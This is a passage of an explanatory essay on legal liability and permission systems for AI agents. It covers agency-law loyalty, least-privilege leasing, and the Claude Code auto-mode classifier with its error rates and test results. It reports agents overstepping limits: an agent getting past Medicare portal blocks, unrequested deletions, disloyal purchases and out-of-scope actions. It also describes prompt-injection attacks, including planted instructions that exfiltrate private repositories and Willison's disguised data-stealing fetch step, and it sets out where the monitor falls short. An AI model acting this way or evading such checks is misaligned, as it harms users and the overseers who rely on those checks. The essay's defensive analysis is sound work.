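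The opposite rule would be worse, even though this one seems harsh on the office. If principals could keep the profitable deals and disown the others, every vendor would carry the risk, and vendors would stop dealing with agents. An implied warranty of authority also protects vendors by letting them sue a human agent who exceeds the authority given and causes them a loss, but if the agent is an AI, the vendor has to sue someone else.

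### The purchase that was within the limit

An AI agent can make a disloyal purchase without exceeding the user's limits. In Desai and Riedl's example, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent buys one for $350 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller, although an identical one is available elsewhere for $300. The user is probably pleased and may never learn that they overpaid by $50.

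A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Because the duty is a standard, the principal doesn't have to list every possible conflict of interest. No spending ceiling could replace that duty, since $350 is well below $450.

The conflict can arise without a commission. Desai and Riedl also imagine an agent that chooses the more expensive seller because that seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the agent picked up in training. Some users would happily pay $50 for that commitment, but the agent did not ask this user.

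Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl argue that these aims miss the problem, because the agent was helpful and the user came to no obvious harm. They propose that agents should also be loyal to the user and tell third parties that they are dealing with an AI agent. Loyalty is difficult to add because models generally give a deploying company's instructions priority over a user's. This lets a company stop users from getting illegal material, but it also lets a shopping service quietly favour certain sellers. A workable loyalty requirement would have to distinguish between these two kinds of instruction.

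Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to prevent by technical means, though they don't want courts to treat software as a human agent. A seller's website can require a login and a valid card, and a bank can reverse a disputed payment. Before doing anything irreversible, an agent can explain how it understands the task, so that the user can add a price limit or correct a mistake.

These protections suit shopping better than other work. A bank may recover the $480 spent on desk fans, but it can't restore a deleted branch or recall a staff list that has been sent. Desai and Riedl are fairly confident that logins and similar barriers will hold back agents that go wrong, but in the Medicare incident an agent got around such barriers.

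### Someone to judge and someone to pay

Under a standard, someone has to decide what was reasonable before a dispute can be settled, and that decision helps whoever lost money only if someone has to pay.

A Canadian case shows why both are necessary. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to honour it. The customer went to a civil tribunal, where the airline argued, as Desai and Riedl quote, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument. If it had accepted it, the customer would have borne the loss, because the chatbot had no money to pay a judgement.

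Someone impartial also has to decide when compensation is due. Suppose the company that sells the purchasing agent promises to refund any unreasonable purchase, but decides for itself what counts. It can afford the refund, but it has an incentive to find that buying three years of coffee was reasonable. The office has the opposite incentive, so it would be an equally poor judge. A tribunal, an arbitrator or an insurer with no stake in the particular order could do better, at least for losses large enough to be worth pursuing.

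### User, deployer or developer?

Three parties could plausibly pay for the purchasing agent's mistakes: the office that uses it, the software company that deploys it as a product, and the developer that trained the model. Each can prevent only some of these mistakes.

| Who pays | What they can change | The problem if they pay for everything |
|---|---|---|
| User | Instructions, spending limits, which accounts to connect | They can't retrain the model and may not see the deployer's instructions |
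| Deployer | Tools, default limits, confirmation steps | Users may give careless instructions, knowing that someone else will pay |
| Developer | Training and testing | It doesn't know what each office needs, and may train the model to refuse too much |

A sensible starting point is to charge the loss to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 offices use the agent, and each year it signs an unwanted contract at ten of them, costing each $2,000. The total loss is $20,000 a year, an average of $20 per office. An office could prevent its share by checking for new contracts every month, but this would take $50 of the manager's time a year, so no office would bother. The deployer could add a confirmation step for $5,000. It gains nothing directly from doing so if the offices bear the loss, but if it has to bear the loss itself, the step pays for itself in about three months.

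Competition probably won't persuade the deployer either, because offices probably can't tell which product signs fewer bad contracts. Each office sees one such contract in a hundred years of use, on average.

Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply depends on what caused it. If the office's instructions were far too vague, it was the office. If the model follows planted instructions whichever company deploys it, training the model better may be cheaper than fixing every product separately. A court would often have to divide the loss, since a mistake like the coffee contract can involve a vague instruction, a missing confirmation step and a poorly trained model together.

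In practice, users may bear much of the loss. Software companies' terms of service typically disclaim any promise that the software will work perfectly, and Desai and Riedl note doubts about how well product liability works for software. They want the companies behind AI agents to be responsible, and warn that the more people treat software as an independent actor, the more easily those companies will avoid paying. They also suggest that a law might protect companies that can prove through rigorous testing that they followed best practice. That would reward careful testing, but a company might prepare its agent for the tests and neglect whatever the tests don't cover.

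Terms of service don't bind an outsider who never accepted them, such as Services Australia. In the Medicare incident there was also no need to divide the blame between developer, deployer and user, because OpenAI was all three. Yet the government couldn't claim for any loss it didn't know about, and it heard nothing until 10 September, twelve weeks after the access, and then only through an email to a public mailbox.

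The government's review of the incident therefore recommended considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also called for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Offences of this type generally punish an organisation for not taking adequate steps to stop wrongdoing done on its behalf. No one would have to show that the software, or anyone at the company, intended to break in, but someone would still have to judge whether the steps were adequate.

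### Which agent was it?

Liability also depends on tracing an act to an agent, and the agent to a person or company. A human agent who hides the principal's existence becomes personally responsible for the contract, and so has a good reason to name the principal. If an AI agent hides its principal, the other side may find nobody to sue.

It is harder to identify who is responsible for an agent when no money changes hands at first, because a card payment usually identifies someone. Riedl and Desai describe bots that book restaurant tables for resale. If nobody turns up, the restaurant loses an evening's custom and may not know who was behind the booking. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has argued for something like a licence plate for AI agents. Riedl and Desai point out that bad actors would ignore such a requirement, although honest companies' agents could still carry plates, which would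 let a restaurant refuse bookings from agents without one.

Even inside one organisation, the records may identify the wrong actor. An agent that works through an employee's account can leave the same trace as the employee, so if a colleague's job is cancelled, the log may not show whether a person or a program did it. When one agent passes work to another, Anthropic explains, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised even if the user never asked for it. To trace a bad order, the organisation would need a record of each handover back to something a person wrote.

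Desai and Riedl caution that an AI system's stated reasons for an action may not match how it reached its decision, and they doubt that such an explanation should establish liability. They still favour explanations because they help users contest and reverse an action.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

Liability is weakest where the principal can't be sued or doesn't expect to be caught. *Law-Following AI* (2025) argues that in high-stakes uses, especially in government, the law should require AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their principals tell them not to. Government is the central example because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from having to pay for unlawful acts.

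The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and obey the law only when doing so serves them. A henchman may look law-abiding for years, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Making its principal liable gives it a reason to avoid only those violations that somebody is likely to detect and trace. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders out of respect for the law, and a government that replaced them with henchmen would lose that protection.

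Under the proposal, the law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Developers wouldn't have to translate statutes into code, since models can already read and reason about ordinary legal language. The proposal would prioritize central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, and would let an agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal. The acceptable level of legal risk is itself a standard, so somebody still has to judge whether an agent took too much risk.

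An agent with a strong tendency to obey computer-crime laws might have stopped at the Medicare portal's blocks. It could still have deleted the old branches, because misreading a colleague's request is usually not illegal. The phonograph purchase is an intermediate case, since it was lawful for the user but a human agent would have broken a legal duty by making it. Obeying the law can therefore prevent some of the worst overreach, but the principal has to set limits to prevent most of the ordinary kind.

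*Law-Following AI* proposes that deployers show an agent follows the law before they are allowed to use it in high-stakes settings. A principal could apply the same idea in stages, according to how much harm each kind of act can do. The purchasing agent might start by drafting orders, then place small orders for goods the office can return, but need a person's agreement for any contract. A few acts, such as signing a lease or dismissing a cleaner, could stay off limits however well the agent performs. Those limits hold without a judge or anyone to pay damages, as long as the office never connects the agent to a tool that can do those things.

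## How do permission systems for AI agents combine rules and standards?

A permission system decides whether each action an AI agent attempts goes ahead, stops or waits for approval. These systems usually begin with rules, because ordinary software can apply a rule without understanding the task. Most of the evidence on how they perform comes from coding agents, whose users deal with permissions every day.

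### Least privilege

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a job requires. For the purchasing agent, this might mean a payment card that works only at the twelve approved vendors, and no access to the staff list.

Giving a program only the permissions its job requires works well when somebody knows in advance what those are, as with a program that makes the same backup every night. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a harder case. A programmer asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository (a store of code) on GitHub. The assistant needs two read-only tools. But if the programmer connects it with a common type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every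 repository the programmer can open. A narrower token would suit this task but not the next one, which is to fix a broken program and so requires writing code. Partway through the repair, the assistant might also discover that the fault lies in a second repository.

People tend to respond by granting too much access. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

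Software could instead use a task's description to predict which permissions the task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared two models on this. RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the purpose, withheld at least one necessary permission on 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku did so on 11%, but left more unnecessary permissions in place. Tasks missing a necessary permission would fail if the system enforced the predictions strictly.

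Governments and AI companies still start from least privilege, but they increasingly want an agent's permissions to depend on its current task instead of staying with it from one task to the next. The agent's developer ties permissions to the task, blocks some actions entirely and checks each tool call before it runs. The deployer adjusts those limits to its own business and decides which actions need fresh authorisation. The cloud platform supplies an isolated environment that restricts access to both files and the network, because an agent that can reach only one of these is much less likely to find a secret and send it out.

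Tomašev and colleagues propose varying how an agent gets permissions according to the stakes. An agent could hold standing permissions for routine tasks that can easily be undone. For high-stakes tasks, it would get access only when needed and only until the task ended, sometimes only after a person approved it. An agent that delegated part of its work to another agent would pass on only the permissions for that part.

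### Authority on a lease

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, a system in which an agent acquires authority during a task and gives it back. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope of permissions that the agent may request without a change of policy. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling, which forbids certain combinations of permissions. The agent holds any permission above the baseline on a lease that expires, and each lease uses part of a budget that refills over time.

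The cost per minute is

s × (the sum of h × w over all the extra permissions the agent holds)

Here w is the power of a permission, which might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The number h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The number s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination.

The most important forbidden combination is exposure to text from outsiders, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send data out or change things outside. An agent with all three could read a planted instruction, find a secret and publish it. With one of the three, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3, but the system never allows all three.

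In the paper's example, the assistant's baseline lets it read public issues, which anybody can write, so it already has the first part. The charge for reading a public repository's code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write there gives the assistant a way to publish information, so the charge for reading and writing together is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An assistant that reads for six minutes to find a fault, then adds write access for six minutes and gives everything back, is charged 93 units. This total includes a slightly higher rate of 14 units a minute for the last six minutes, because the assistant made a second request. One that asks for both permissions at the start and keeps them for twenty minutes is charged 240 units.

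The assistant's planner receives these costs before it chooses the next action. A 2004 report proposed pricing access for people in the US intelligence services, but people would find it tiresome to compare prices before opening every document. Software can do this easily, and it may need to, because in an earlier test that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

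The ceiling also depends on what the agent has already read. Once the agent has seen private code, it can't write to a public repository for the rest of the session, even if it gives up access to that code. In a simulated attack, a planted instruction makes the agent request access to one private repository a minute and try to publish the contents. The ceiling blocks publication, and the budget runs short after eight repositories. The owner then gets a single request covering 22 more, which looks very odd because the agent's task is to summarize public issues.

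The same ceiling would stop the purchasing agent from emailing a vendor after it had opened both the staff list and a vendor's web page. This would block even ordinary orders, so the office would need to do any work with the staff list in a separate session.

Nobody has tested whether planners respond to the prices. An agent might ignore them, or save its budget by leaving the job unfinished. The ceiling holds either way, provided every action passes through the system that issues permissions and somebody has labelled the sensitive data correctly. The budget is weaker protection, because it limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but an agent can send a staff list in about a second. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want either the ceiling to cover any permission whose misuse can't be undone, or a person to approve each use.

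### What agents can reach together

Two agents that each look safe can cause a loss together. Suppose the purchasing agent can't pay invoices, so the office adds a second agent that can pay them but can't place orders. The payment agent releases money when a delivery note appears in a shared folder, and the purchasing agent can write to that folder. Between them, they could pay for toner that never arrived.

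Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that checking each agent's permissions separately misses such combinations. His method starts by placing every resource on a tree of the organisation's divisions and departments. The distance between two resources is

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, counting the whole organisation as 0, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. For two highly sensitive resources with an F of 1.75, the distance is about 0.22 if they are in different departments of one division and 0.875 if they are in different divisions.

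The next step is to draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The arrow counts only if the distance that their permissions span reaches a threshold. Each agent's effective autonomy is then everything it can do itself, plus everything that can be done by any agent it can reach by following the arrows.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may span more than a set distance, someone must have authorised every arrow, and the arrows must not create a dangerous combination, such as letting an agent influence the approver of its own request or linking two areas that the organisation wants to keep apart. If the arrow from the purchasing agent to the payment agent counts, the pair breaks the third condition, even though neither agent has unusual permissions.

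The method deliberately assumes the worst, since an arrow means only that influence is possible. It also puts reading a file and deleting it at distance zero from each other because they concern the same file, although the harm could be very different. Parisel illustrates the method on an invented company and doesn't test it on a real one. It seems most useful for finding pairs of agents that somebody should look at, though an office with two agents could probably do this on paper.

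### How much work to put under review

Reviewers have limited time, so somebody has to decide how to spread it. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a formula for how much of each kind of task to delegate under review. Let σ be the share that the agent gets right before anybody corrects it. Up to a cap, the amount is proportional to

σ × √(σ(1 − σ))

with the overall level set just high enough to meet a quality target. The result is greatest at σ = 0.75. A task that the agent gets right 99% of the time receives only about 30% as much. Azevedo's explanation is that reviewers rarely find errors in very reliable work, and that very unreliable work mostly needs redoing anyway.

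This is reasonable advice on where reviewers should spend their time, but it is less convincing as advice on what to delegate, because most principals would rather hand over the task that the agent gets right 99% of the time. The formula also leaves out the size of the harm, so buying the wrong stapler counts as much as signing the wrong lease.

Azevedo's point about what he calls masking is more useful. Suppose the agent gets 70% of orders right, and the manager reviews them all and catches 80% of the mistakes. The office then receives the right goods 94% of the time. A manager who looks only at deliveries may conclude that the agent is 94% reliable and stop reviewing, after which the figure falls to 70%. The office can avoid this by recording what the agent proposed before anyone changed it. With that record, it can also work out how much review it needs. To get 90% of orders right, the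 manager would have to review at least

(0.90 − 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.80) = 83%

of them. Azevedo checked the theory mainly on simulations built from the same assumptions, so these calculations are only as good as the office's own figures for reliability and mistakes caught.

### How written rules wear out

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users could avoid repeated prompts by writing allow-rules, which let matching commands run without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how these rules worked in practice.

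By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules such as one that allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

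Each of these rules probably seemed sensible to a user who had just approved a tenth harmless Python script. In Kaplow's cost comparison, frequent use favours rules. Here it favours the broadest rules, because they prevent the most interruptions and the user has to write only one line. The user notices the time saved every day but may never experience the harm.

Users who still saw the prompts approved 97% of them, which alone proves little because most of the commands were surely harmless. When Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected 39% of the plans. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger. Still, the gap suggests that people use their judgement when they have a real choice, and that a prompt about one command in the middle of a task rarely gives them one.

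Written prohibitions have a different weakness in that software may not enforce them. Many programmers put instructions for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md. The model reads the file, but the instructions don't block anything by themselves. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 such public files and found that only about 4–16% of the security rules matched a control already built into Claude Code, depending on how close the match had to be.

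A setting can enforce "Never run npm publish", since software can recognise that command and refuse it, but not "Never put customer secrets in logs", because somebody has to judge what counts as a secret. The two look alike in the file, and the programmer gets no signal that only the first can be enforced with a setting. Yan's search found about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, and programmers could enforce some of the others with extra code. Even so, many limits written as rules are standards by Kaplow's definition, and the model determines what they require when it acts.

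### A standard applied before each action

Anthropic responded to rules that had become less effective with auto mode, in which software replaces most of the permission prompts. It began as an option. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan as of 12 November 2026.

In the auto mode that Anthropic describes, an action goes through up to three checks. First, a fixed list allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. The user's narrow allow-rules also apply at this stage, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows "python". Next, the agent may edit files freely inside the project, because programmers keep a history of those files and can review and reverse the changes. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests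 and changes to files outside the project, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action.

| Action | What settles it | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | A fixed list | Rule |
| Editing files inside the project | The file's location | Rule |
| Running a shell command | The classifier's view of its effects and of what the user authorised | Standard, with rules as guidance |
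| Sending secrets outside | The classifier's view of what is secret, with no exception for consent | Standard that the user can't waive in auto mode |

The classifier applies more than twenty rules for blocking actions, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code and bypassing other people's review. It allows narrow exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists. It then considers what the user authorised. An action isn't authorised merely because it serves the user's goal. For example, a user who asks "can we fix this?" hasn't authorised a fix. Anything the agent chose for itself is also unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

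The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that its tools return. The agent therefore can't influence the decision by justifying its actions, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier. The drawback is that if the agent cancels job "abc123", for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

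In August, Anthropic described "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The classifier should never approve these, even at the user's request. A user who wants to go ahead must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. A hard deny is only partly a rule. It removes only the question of whether the user consented, and the classifier still has to judge whether a file is confidential and whether its destination is trusted.

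When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### People and the classifier

Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks in an artificial environment. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

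The human reviewers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The reviewers approved 800 commands that auto mode blocked, and refused only 6 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share blocked from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this as "alarm fatigue", in which people learn to ignore constant and mostly unnecessary warnings.

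The testers weren't risking their own code, and someone protecting a real database might read the prompts more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the classifier to judge than a request where the user's consent was unclear. The study is strong evidence that people approve prompts without reading them carefully, but weaker evidence that auto mode stops 89% of harmful actions in real work.

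Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

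These figures come from actual work, but users chose their own mode. People who approve actions manually may do so because their work is more dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

A test of planted instructions gave an even better result, but auto mode contributed only a little to it. The company Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With the permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, so the models were already resisting nearly all of these attacks without auto mode.

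Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response.

### Forty harmless blocks

In March 2026, Anthropic had published less favorable results. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, its check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones (the false-positive rate). On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check let 17% through (the false-negative rate). With so few cases, the true false-negative rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

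Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudged consent, as with the proposed code change. Sometimes the classifier treated one earlier approval as permission for everything similar. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 overreach. At the March rates, the classifier blocks about 8 of those 10 (83%) and misses about 2. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions (0.4%). Only one block in six is therefore correct, despite the low false-positive rate, because harmless actions are so much more common.

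Whether 40 mistaken blocks are too many depends on what each one costs. In auto mode, a blocked agent usually tries another way. If a retry costs 10 cents of computing time, the 40 blocks cost $4, and the check is worthwhile only if the overreaching actions it stops would do more than about 48 cents of harm on average. If each block instead ended the session and a person had to restart it at a cost of $10, the blocks would cost $400 and the threshold would rise to about $48.

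Cheap retries also affect how strict the check should be. The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Here is what each arrangement would do with the same 10,000 actions:

| Check | Overreaching actions stopped, of 10 | Harmless actions blocked, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9.3 | 849 |
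| Both stages | 8.3 | 40 |

Dropping the second stage would stop about one more overreaching action and block about 809 more harmless ones. At 10 cents a retry, that costs roughly $80, which would be worth paying if the command could delete a customer database but not if it could only spoil a scratch file. However, an agent under the first stage alone would reach its limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 under both stages. Beyond that limit, a person has to approve actions again, so a block costs more than a retry.

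### Writing down the scope

If the classifier's main weakness is judging what users have consented to, users could help by stating their consent more clearly. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The agents worked through 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task came with a list of what the agent was allowed to change.

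The checkers did badly at first. They approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They blocked authorised actions about as often as unauthorised ones, so there was no clear sign that they could tell the two apart.

But of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a restriction that wasn't in the user's request or anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets and didn't mention that colleagues' files were off limits. It's reasonable for a checker to treat such a request cautiously, but it can't check for a restriction that nobody has stated. These unstated restrictions probably explain much of the difference from Anthropic's 17%, which came from cases where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

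Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, saying whose files the agent could change, in which environment and for which project. They showed the checkers the same actions again:

| Coding agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
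| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

(The "before" figures come from asking the checkers a second time, so they differ a little from the first run.)

Both kinds of error fell, whereas making a checker stricter or more lenient usually reduces one kind and increases the other, as with Anthropic's two stages. Using a more capable model did no better. Codex then approved slightly more out-of-scope actions. Claude Code approved far fewer, but only because the model refused to give a verdict at the second stage, and Claude Code treats that refusal as a block.

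Giving the checkers more information about the files didn't help by itself either. When nine models took the same test, the checkers approved 58% of out-of-scope actions without the extra information and 59% with it. Once the request stated the scope, the same information reduced approvals of these actions from 9% to 1%. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague is useful only if the checker also knows that colleagues' files are off limits.

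The added sentence also changed what the agents tried to do. When they repeated all the tasks with it, none attempted an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs.

This was a best case, because each sentence contained the exact restriction the researchers used for marking. Real users will forget some restrictions. But a sentence takes almost no effort to write, and it provides a fact to use when applying the standard "did the user authorise this?" "Delete my local branches that I've already merged" leaves much less to judge than "clean up old branches". The office could similarly tell its agent to cancel only orders it placed itself this month.

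### When a person should still look

Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but the case for review depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how carefully the person looks.

Suppose again that one action in 1,000 overreaches and that the classifier misses 17% of those. If a mistake on a live database costs $50,000, the expected loss is $8.50 an action. An engineer who catches half of the missed mistakes saves $4.25 an action, so a $3 check is worth making. For a file worth $20, the expected loss is about a third of a cent, so a human check would cost more than it saves.

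Even on the database, a check isn't worth $3 if the engineer clicks through the prompts without reading them. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%, and at that rate a check saves about 44 cents. Manual review of production changes therefore makes sense only if prompts are rare enough for people to read them, and using auto mode for routine work helps keep them rare.

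Vorwerck (2026) reports for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production* that companies using auto mode already divide the work in roughly this way. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving car company, block the most dangerous commands in their settings, including those that delete whole folders, so these commands never reach the classifier. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails and messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand.

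In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asks for more independent evidence. He also describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop, in which the instructions for a piece of software include a step to fetch files with a particular program before running the tests. The command looks routine and serves the user's goal, but the program steals all the data it can find.

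Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The office could do the equivalent by giving its agent a prepaid card holding one month's budget for supplies. A convincing fake vendor might get past the agent, the classifier and the manager, but it couldn't take more than the balance on the card.
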